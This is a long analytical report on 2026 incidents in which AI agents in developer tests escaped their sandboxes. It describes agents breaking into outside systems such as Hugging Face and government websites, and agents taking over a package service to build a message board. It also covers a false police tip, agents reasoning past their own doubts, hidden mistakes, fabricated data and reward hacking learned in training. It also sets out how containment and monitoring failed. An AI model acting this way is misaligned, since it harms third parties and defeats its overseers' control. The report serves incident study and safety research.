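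Schneier is right about the wording of the prompt, but the wording is a narrow basis for judging conduct. A human security tester with the same brief would hardly think it allowed them to invent people to pressure a volunteer.

Pinsent Masons also mentions a more cynical suggestion, that the incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' products. The case AISI found is hard to fit into that theory, because AISI is a government institute with no product to sell and had to admit to weaknesses in its own monitoring.

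### OpenAI's smaller cases, Meta, Google and Moonshot

In early August OpenAI confirmed that AISI had been testing one of its models. It also disclosed another incident, in which a mistake in an Irregular exercise gave OpenAI's models internet access. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes Irregular as saying that in "a few interactions" unintended access "led some models to take offensive security actions in the real world". Irregular said it had fixed the underlying problems.

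Meta's and Google's cases came from the same partner's tests. The public accounts don't establish whether the models in either case had signs that their targets were real and carried on anyway, and a statement that the test partner made a configuration mistake doesn't answer that question. Anthropic needed weeks of work to answer it for Claude, and the answer changed its view of what had gone wrong.

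For Moonshot the evidence is weaker still, because it rests on Frontier Security's disputed account of the Kimi K3 test.

OpenAI's models account for several other entries in Willison's list, including incidents on public wikis and at RubyGems, a public repository for Ruby software. On 16 September, OpenAI published six more reports. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, all six arose during training or evaluation, and they included attempts to conceal mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission.

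Acting without permission can become a control failure. Hiding a mistake or inventing data is closer to dishonesty, and an agent can do either without accessing any system it shouldn't. Such dishonesty still matters for understanding the larger incidents, because investigators reconstruct what happened partly from what agents write about their own work.

OpenAI promised to report such events more systematically, including attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

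### Web forms and a false murder tip

Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October concerned less dramatic behaviour during more ordinary work, in which nobody had asked Claude to attack anything. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for software developers, the cases Anthropic described in detail arose during tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis, filling in forms and collecting data.

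Anthropic sorts the cases into four groups. In these, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, reached data that required an access token or a fee, or got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. The server and the restricted data belonged to outsiders, while Anthropic itself had set the limits on the fetching tool. The forms may have had no technical barrier at all, only an instruction or the model's own judgement about when to stop.

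Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government site but submitted them anyway. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

The case that drew the most attention happened on 18 July. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already publicly available, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings.

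The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. In a statement, the department said that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators" and called on technology companies to take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to the police.

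Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as given. That doesn't explain the police tip very well, because nothing appears to have blocked the model. It had a form and a vague instruction to do something with it. The model mistakenly treated a real police service as practice material, and the people who designed the exercise had made much the same mistake when they pointed a model at random live websites.

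Anthropic says that all the cases it has found in these groups had minimal impact and were much less serious than the break-ins. It does not name the organisations and gives less detail about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the impact was minimal. The Philadelphia case is an exception, because the police checked their own records and confirmed what had happened to the tip. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

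### Failures in ordinary use

Nearly all the known incidents come from tests. Even the WorkOS breach began in a test, if the researcher who came forward is right. One possible reason is that these failures seldom happen elsewhere. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic thinks Claude is unlikely to behave as it did in the four break-ins unless someone tells it to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic's public products also have filters that the test runs lacked.

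These arguments are good for hacking but less convincing for the October cases, which arose from the sort of task that customers give an agent every day. Some of those cases happened while Anthropic's own staff were using Claude for their work. There is no obvious reason why a filter for cyberattacks would block a web form. Anthropic accepts some of this. According to the Korean summary of its October disclosure, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but that vague tasks come up daily in real use.

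Another possible reason is that developers have mostly searched records of their own tests. Anthropic's list of what it scanned among its 481 million records includes the work of its red team (staff who attack its models to find weaknesses), other evaluations and training environments, but not customers' sessions. If an agent misbehaves on a customer's own machines, the developer may never see the evidence.

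Users report failures of this kind. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected thousands of posts on X about chatbots and agents from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to the website Claw Times, the centre identified nearly 700 cases of what it calls scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, and the rate rose fivefold over six months. The cases include agents that deleted files and ignored direct commands.

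The fivefold rise in complaints doesn't show that each agent became less reliable, because many more people may have been using agents, and talking about them, by the end of that period. Users are also more likely to post about a spectacular failure than a dull one, and they can't post about a failure they never noticed. The study is reasonable evidence that agents disobey people in everyday use, but it can't show how often. When an agent deletes a user's files, the person harmed is usually the one who gave it access, which makes this a different sort of failure from breaking into a stranger's server.

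## Where did actual containment differ from what was assumed?

Most of the operators involved had a false belief about their own systems. Anthropic thought its hacking tests ran offline, and OpenAI thought it had cut its agents off from the internet and from one another. The table compares five such assumptions with what investigators found.

| Assumption | Who relied on it | What was true |
|---|---|---|
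| The agents have no internet connection | Anthropic, OpenAI | Irregular's exercises had an open path, and OpenAI's agents could get out through internal services |
| The supporting service is safe | OpenAI | The package service could reach the internet and did not keep its users apart |
| The partner's environment is verified | Anthropic | Neither company had checked every path out |
| Several layers of defence stand in the way | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic relied largely on one layer, and several of OpenAI's depended on the same service |
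| Staff will notice trouble and act | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic reviewed only some runs, and OpenAI's staff saw warning signs but let the tests go on |

### Five assumptions

Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, which staff also wrongly believed. At OpenAI the same belief was half true, because the agents had no direct connection. But OpenAI's technical report describes two internal services that could fetch outside material for them, the package service and a web cache that some research workloads used to read internet content under central controls. On 26 May, agents used the web cache to write to Hugging Face with login tokens that users had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has found no link between that episode and the July attack.

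The package service was a security measure, but it had to connect to both the internet and the agents. This put complicated software on the boundary between them, where any serious flaw could give the agents a way out. The software also wasn't designed to hide users' activity from one another. Wijk and colleagues note that agents could see one another installing packages even before they began exchanging messages.

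In its August summary, OpenAI says that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, and that the agents then combined several previously unknown flaws in the package service. Such a test can confirm that the known ways out are closed, but not that there are no others. It also goes out of date, because a stronger model may find a route that the testers and earlier models missed.

Anthropic's case involved a much simpler flaw, an open internet connection. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the connection until July. It says either company could have found the problem by testing every path to the internet before the exercises began, watching the logs as they ran, or reading the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. When two companies share responsibility for a test, each may assume that the other has done the checks.

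The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the weak point was the supply chain for evaluations, and that the places where developers deliberately remove safeguards are less controlled than anyone assumed. The supply chain explains the Irregular cases well, but not OpenAI's July incident, because OpenAI ran those tests on its own infrastructure. The point about weaker control where safeguards are removed applies to both.

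Staff could miss an incident because Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally had automated systems review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events, and the July search found just six incident runs among 141,006. A random tenth of those runs would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.9⁶), and a random hundredth about a 6% chance. The reviewing system would then still have had to identify the run as an incident.

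OpenAI had software that read agents' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not the tests from which the agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Why layers fail together

The usual answer to imperfect barriers is to use several. Suppose a sandbox has three layers and each fails in one run out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one run out of a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

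Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause that defeats all three at once, such as one stolen password that unlocks everything. The shared cause then occurs in 0.1 × 0.01 of runs, or one in 1,000. The remaining failures still have to coincide by chance, which adds less than one in a million:

P(all three fail) ≈ 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001

A complete failure is now about 1,000 times more likely, although each layer is as reliable as before. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. A fourth layer would reduce the risk to one in 100 million if all the layers were independent, but if it shared the same weakness, the risk would stay at about one in 1,000. Reducing the shared part from a tenth of failures to a hundredth would cut the risk to roughly one in 10,000.

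The difference matters when a developer runs many tests. Over 10,000 runs, a failure rate of one in a million would probably produce no failures, while a rate of one in 1,000 would produce about ten.

The figures are only illustrative, and the calculation understates the risk in one respect because it treats failures as accidents that happen at a fixed rate. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget may search for a weak point for hours. At OpenAI, an agent that found one could also post it on the message board, where other agents could use it immediately. The runs, like the layers, were therefore not independent of one another.

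At least two weaknesses could each cause more than one of OpenAI's barriers to fail. The first was a login for the package service that many research workloads shared. Agents first used this login to leave notes for one another, and on 26 June they exploited a flaw that gave it administrator access. The second was the service itself. Agents in separate runs could all reach it, and it could reach the internet, so agents could use it to get around both the barrier between agents and the barrier to the outside. They got around both in May, a month before they took administrator control of the service.

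On 9 July, for example, an agent that had taken full control of the virtual machine housing its sandbox tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, as intended, but the agent then got out through the package service.

OpenAI had already removed the shared login from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after the earlier compromise. This addressed one common cause but not the other.

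A monitoring system can have the same weakness as the barriers it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the secrets agents read inside OpenAI on 19 July included credentials for the tool that had raised the alarm earlier that day. If the agents had obtained those credentials a week earlier, OpenAI might have been less able to rely on the alarm.

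Anthropic wrote in August that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the setup of the test environment. It had no reliable process for confirming that the environment was sealed, no clear limits in the prompt, and no monitoring that could intervene during these runs. If a single layer fails once in 100 runs and nothing backs it up, the whole system also fails once in 100 runs.

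The models' safety training should have been another layer of containment, but the setup error that opened the network may have weakened that too. Anthropic thinks that telling Claude it had no internet access may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real. That doubt could have made the model less cautious about using the network.

Anthropic later tested its monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. A monitor that reviews transcripts after a run would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. It caught the other two. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

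These results are some evidence that layers can be made more independent. A monitor that judges an agent by the agent's own explanation may repeat the agent's mistakes, whereas a rule that blocks a forbidden connection doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. But Anthropic ran these checks after it knew what had happened, so the results are weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle a new kind of failure.

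### The signals at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before July. The earliest known sign is a file that an agent wrote to the package service on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to get online through the package service, leaving a file there.

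Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database. It guessed that agents elsewhere might have a copy and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 13 May, other agents had begun to find such notes. They had all received the same login, so they could reply without breaking into anything.

On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the package service, partly by using information from the message board. At about the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of unauthorized internet access. Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers 46 days later. The team had already seen agents communicating with one another and a gap in the network boundary, the two things that made the July attack possible.

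On June 17, the agents held their first confirmed two-way exchange on a second copy of the package service, and on June 26 they took administrator control of the service. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to an agent scanning the research network. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

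That decision was partly defensible, because a hacking test is supposed to produce scanning, and an alert about scanning may mean that the test is working. But the agents were using OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was not a target in the exercise, as a stepping stone. The responders also knew about the message board, and OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone.

The agents kept control of the service for another week. Late on 4 July, their heavy use crashed it. Staff restoring it the next day found an unauthorised user account and add-ons that let agents run commands, and realised that agents had taken administrator control. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software.

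In the repair, staff addressed the flaws they knew about by blocking the route to administrator access and restricting the requests that agents could make. At first this worked, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

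According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. Yet one team had seen agents using it in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. This information had not reached the people who decided whether the tests could resume. If it had, they would have had reason to ask why supposedly isolated agents were cooperating, and to doubt that closing only the known holes was adequate.

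Besides leaving a way out open, the delay may have affected the research model behind most of the July attack, which was in training while the unofficial message board and the internet route existed. OpenAI notes this overlap when it describes how quickly agents built a replacement board after the repair.

OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter summary it published the same day says "should have". "Should have" seems right, at least for 27 June, when responders already had a good description of what the agents were doing.

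Nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the company's own inquiry. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report that provides some outside evidence. According to the newspaper, two employees emailed senior executives months before the incident to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw these messages, but it relied on the employees' word that OpenAI added no new security measures in response.

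If the report is accurate, the gap in monitoring was not a complete surprise to OpenAI's management. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, argues that the management should be replaced. But the emails show only that staff had raised a concern about monitoring, not that anyone had predicted an attack on another company.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face's systems. That judgement is made with hindsight, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but the people who investigated it let the run continue.

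### How long discovery took

The delay between an incident and its discovery ranged from hours to more than half a year. The table gives the best estimate for each case whose dates are clear enough. Where only the month is known, it gives a range.

| Case | Began | First noticed | Who noticed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, outside systems | January | August | Anthropic, in old records | 6–8 months |
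| Earliest of the three Claude cases disclosed in July | April | 24 July | Anthropic, in old records | 12–16 weeks |
| Internet access by OpenAI's agents | 26 May | About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team | Very short |
| Medicare statistics site | 18 June | August | OpenAI, in old records | 6–11 weeks |
| New South Wales fire records | June | By 1 October | OpenAI, in old records | Up to 4 months |
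| Takeover of OpenAI's package service | 26 June | 27 June | OpenAI's security tool | 1 day |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face | Under 3 days |
| Compromise leading into OpenAI's research cluster | 13 July | 19 July | OpenAI's security tool | 6 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | Anthropic | Up to 81 days |
| AISI hacking test | 25 July | By 28 July | AISI's security team | Up to 3 days |
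| WorkOS | 25 October | By 2 November | WorkOS | Up to 8 days |

Two of the short delays are misleading. OpenAI's internal team noticed the forbidden internet access almost at once, but 55 days passed before the company connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. The alert about the package service came within a day, but staff took nine days to recognise that agents had taken administrator control.

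For some of the remaining cases, the known dates give only a rough upper limit on how long the incident went unnoticed. Google's incident happened in May and became public on 18 September, up to four and a half months later. The incidents on public wikis and Wikimedia sites also began in May. Those on public wikis became public by 11 September, and those on Wikimedia sites by 7 October. The published dates for Meta's case, the OpenAI model in Irregular's test, RubyGems and Kimi K3 are too vague for a useful estimate of when anyone noticed.

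The January incident took longest to find even though Anthropic was looking for incidents of this kind. In July, the company wanted to disclose quickly and relied on AI agents to pick out the test runs that might have had internet access. The agents missed the January records. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began scanning 481 million transcripts, although The Next Web reports that it took that scan to find them.

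People often didn't know that the agents had entered their systems, even though the agents had used basic methods. The two organisations that Anthropic contacted in July, for example, had been unaware. In the Mythos 5 case, PyPI's automatic defences reacted, but this didn't lead anyone back to Anthropic's test, and Anthropic didn't learn of the break-in at the security company until July.

Hugging Face and WorkOS did better, as both noticed unusual activity during or soon after it. But the attack on Hugging Face was large and noisy, so its success is weak evidence that an ordinary company would notice a single careful agent.

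The final compromise at OpenAI was also noisy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, argues in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that it was broad enough to get noticed and "gave the whole game away". The dates support his argument, since agents had been back on the internet for 11 days by 19 July and OpenAI found them only through what they did inside its network. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have taken longer to learn what they had done.

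The agents had time to act even though the alert came quickly. The security tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but staff only began to stop the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the first four hours after the alarm, agents read the 956 secrets and took full control of the machine that hosted the package service. To contain agents that work this fast, staff need to be able to stop them quickly as well as detect them.

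Even after discovering an incident, developers did not always tell those affected immediately. Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations three days after finding the July cases. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials, but was much slower to tell Australian officials. According to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026), OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident in August and told officials on 10 September, 84 days after the agent's visit. It informed the New South Wales government about the fire records only on 1 October.

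The Australian government complained about this, and OpenAI accepted the criticism. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and says it should have handled its response better. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged it should have notified the government sooner and worked more closely with the government after the discovery.

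The delays in the table come only from incidents that somebody eventually found, so an agent that entered a system quietly and left no record that anyone later searched would not appear. The typical delay may therefore be longer than these cases suggest, and dating the known incidents more carefully would not correct for that.

### Tests and internal use

These failures happened in test environments where developers had deliberately switched off protections that cover their public products, so they may be weak evidence of how well those products are contained. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked all three of the incidents it disclosed in July. A separate filter that stops dangerous actions by coding agents would have blocked two of them. An ordinary customer's agent is therefore much better contained than the agents in these tests.

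The objection is weaker for AI that developers use internally. OpenAI's technical report says research workloads "often do not include the production safeguards" that cover products. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so product safeguards would not have applied to it. Its only containment was whatever the research environment provided.

OpenAI's agents also attempted unauthorised access outside hacking tests, during ordinary data-gathering tasks. *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026), which summarises New York Times reporting that OpenAI confirmed, lists four attempts. The targets were the Medicare site, a University of New Mexico digital library (25–26 May), the public data service Data USA (28 May) and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (20–21 June). After running into a block, the agents had looked for other ways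 to get the data. Only the Medicare attempt is known to have succeeded.

These tasks took place during internal training and evaluation, but the models were looking up statistics. OpenAI was not trying to measure how well they could hack, so the need to switch off hacking filters for an accurate score can't explain what happened.

Less is public about everyday work inside the laboratories, but the available details suggest that safeguards there are uneven. OpenAI's reasoning monitors covered a "significant majority" of its internal coding agents before July, so some ran without them. Anthropic put sandboxes or automatic filters on the most autonomous forms of internal use and reviewed its internal coding agents' work afterwards. It extended such reviews to most other internal uses of its frontier agents only after the July incidents. At the end of August, it was still building controls to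 prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

In early April, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional methods of controlling access and monitoring activity. It began a large programme to strengthen security, and most of the teams involved had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic says this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The company's internal systems may therefore have been better protected than the July incidents alone would suggest.

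Serious failures are probably much rarer per task in internal work than in hacking tests, even though internal work has lighter safeguards. In a hacking test, developers tell the agent to attack something and reward it for getting around obstacles, and they run such tests thousands of times. Most internal work involves none of this.

But the consequences could be worse, because an agent doing real work may already have access to valuable systems. In its April risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers the threat of a model using its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. The agents in OpenAI's tests needed about eleven days and several previously unknown flaws to take over a research cluster, but an agent that helps maintain such a cluster might not need to exploit any flaws.

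## Was the cause a faulty setup or a misaligned model?

If badly built tests caused these incidents, developers can prevent the next ones by building better tests. If the models were misaligned, better tests would not fix them, and the same models might act the same way in other work. Anthropic changed its answer to this question within six weeks. OpenAI's evidence differs and mainly concerns how its models were trained.

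### The two diagnoses

The first argument for blaming the setup is that Anthropic had ordered Claude to hack another machine, set no limits on where it could look, and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. An agent that believed this had good reason to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise.

On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic added that the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Fortune (2026) reported this diagnosis the next day, and in September The Next Web still wrote that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". That is true of Claude, which was not in a properly sealed environment. Anthropic still thinks that none of its four incidents would have happened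 in one.

The case for blaming the models rests on what they did after signs appeared that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after working out that its target was real, and Claude Mythos 5 raised an early objection but then reasoned its way out of it. Anyone who hired a human tester would expect that person to stop and ask in these situations.

The case for misalignment is stronger at OpenAI, because its instructions did set a limit. Wijk and colleagues report that the prompts restricted each agent to one flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and attacked Hugging Face anyway. They also did not have the excuse of mistakenly believing that the internet was simulated. OpenAI itself says that its models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

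### Why Anthropic changed its view

The July diagnosis relied on Claude's chain of thought, in which the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. Anthropic accepted that they believed this. On 31 August Anthropic still blamed operational security, but also blamed two alignment problems. In its September assessment, Anthropic calls them biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively to justify continuing the task, and recklessness, which means being willing to do harm to finish it. Anthropic also says there that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

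A simple comparison did much to change the diagnosis. Investigators showed each tool result Mythos 5 had received during the incident, on its own, to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the system as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. The gap was smaller for the internal research model, whose copies classified 66% of the evidence as real, compared with 31% for the original while it was debating the question.

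There is an objection to this comparison. The copies had not read a prompt that called everything a simulation, so even a careful reasoner would have shown some gap. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that the internet is simulated, and each new piece of evidence is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, each piece doubles the odds that the internet is real:

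odds of real to simulated after n pieces = (1 × 2ⁿ) : 99

One or two pieces of evidence should hardly change the model's mind, but after seven the odds are 128 to 99 in favour of a real internet. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, but its evidence was weaker in some respects than in this calculation, because the pieces were not independent and a very good simulation would have produced many of the same signs. The prompt could therefore justify a slow change of mind.

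Investigators paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers soon after it had settled on its plan, about 15% by its 250th action, and close to 0% when it published the package. The original prompt was the same throughout, so it can't explain the fall. The model's commitment to its plan is a better explanation.

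The model's responses to questioning were also suspicious. When it admitted some chance of real harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 2% at most when asked why it was proceeding. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when investigators described the question as a private note that its operators would not read.

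Anthropic's July diagnosis put most of the blame on a configuration mistake, and the company had some incentive to keep it. After a closer look, Anthropic changed to a less flattering diagnosis, which is a modest reason to trust the change.

### Rerunning the incidents

Resampling means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often with one detail changed, to see whether it acts differently. It tests what the model does, so it depends less on what the model says about itself. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic resampled the attack on the real company and varied the evidence.

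| Change to the record | Only read pages or user data | Tried to alter data, bypass a login or scan the system | Total engaging the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record showing a long-established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice from the site that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are all consistent with 48 reruns per condition, which would make the difference between 69% and 67% a single rerun. It makes sense that the registration record had no effect, because the model already identified the company as real in 89% of its answers. It also claimed authorisation in 75% of answers, and its most common explanation was that the organisers had made an arrangement with the company. When investigators asked who had granted permission, it answered every time that nobody had.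 Without being asked, it raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

These results give some support to both diagnoses. A short note from the operator stopped the attack, as we would expect if the setup were at fault. But the model recognized that it lacked permission as soon as someone made it consider whether it had any, and it rarely considered this unasked. That is a fault in the model, even though a clear instruction can compensate for it.

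Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Just before it committed to its plan, investigators added signs that the systems it was using were real. These signs raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without them. It abandoned its original route only after reading a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

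If the model had gone ahead because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it hold back more often. Someone defending the model could reply that it admitted the target might be real but thought this unlikely. That would make its reasoning more honest, but it would still have been risking harm to other people's computers.

Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction. This could make a better prompt an unreliable way to prevent such incidents, because an agent may read its prompt once and then work for a day. The test isn't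 conclusive on that point, since the model was already off course when the reminder came, and a clear limit at the start might have kept it on task.

When investigators reran the internal research model from the moment it had recognised a real company, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when they wrote into its reasoning that the target was real.

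Even with this low figure, the model might eventually have stopped the attack. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, the probability that it had stopped after n sets of ten would be 1 − 0.945ⁿ, which passes one half after about 120 actions. But if the model kept relying on the same faulty argument to continue, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

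The strongest evidence for a faulty setup also comes from the same model. In another set of reruns, Anthropic told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then gave up every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit, but its abort command failed. A working way to stop would probably have prevented both incidents.

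These experiments have limits. Each rerun starts with the model's earlier misconduct in the transcript, which may encourage more of it. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the outside systems' replies, and AI graders judged the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, so the fall from 69% to zero is better evidence than the 69% figure alone.

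### Impossible tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI restricted access to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the evidence about that model comes mainly from records of its tests and training. These records first suggest a problem with the tasks. A known flaw in a program doesn't always make a working attack possible, and ExploitGym's makers could not always tell in advance whether one was. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been answered correctly by any model. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

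If each task had been equally likely to come up on the board, the share would have been 22%. The actual figures imply that an unsolved task accounted for about 47 times as much of the discussion as any other task, on average:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

More than 198 tasks may be truly impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's makers that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited with the intended flaw. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI counted correct answers, which an agent can sometimes get by a route the makers did not intend.

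OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. The two findings overlap, because an agent with a solvable task may finish and leave, while an agent with an impossible task keeps going until its budget runs out. This makes it hard to separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of having more time. In either case, the agents at risk of misbehaving were those with a large budget and no legitimate options left.

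An impossible task was not enough by itself to make an agent use the main board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the board. Even if it had launched only 20,000 and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had one of the unsolved tasks, so most agents with unsolved tasks did not use the board. Many may have had too small a budget. Still, every agent could have reported that it was stuck. The impossible tasks don't fully explain why these agents so rarely gave up, and OpenAI looked for a further explanation in training.

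### What the models learned in training

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a scoring program rewards success. If a task is broken, cheating may be the only way to earn the reward, and training then makes the model more likely to cheat.

OpenAI found that the models involved had earlier been rewarded on tasks they completed by gaining unauthorized access. One task told an agent to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time that way. In another task, an agent had to recreate a hidden piece of software, and it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it.

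This kind of probing beyond the intended boundary, and cheating in general, became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the main attacking model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. These increases fit the theory that training taught the model to behave this way, but they don't prove it, because a model also becomes more capable during training and may find more openings for that reason alone.

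Anthropic's August post describes a test of the theory. The company deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 of its own training environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found to be exploitable. Investigators then put this model through a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The model had a task it could not complete honestly, and a message board had notes on how to attack a simulated Hugging Face. The technical steps were easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill.

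The specially trained model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from roughly 26% to 52%. Neither the ordinary Opus 4.8 nor any other production model in the comparison ever did. In other simulations, the specially trained model tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. None of the 80 environments had been built to teach it to attack Hugging Face, so it had apparently learned something more general about getting a high score.

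Other research suggests the same. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in its training environments went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this result at AISI, and in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* they report some of the same effect outside a developer's own training process.

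The experiment shows that reward hacking in training can produce this sort of attack, but not that it did so in July. Anthropic chose only flawed environments for the experiment, whereas in its April review it had flagged just over a tenth of the environments in normal use. It also didn't have OpenAI's model to test.

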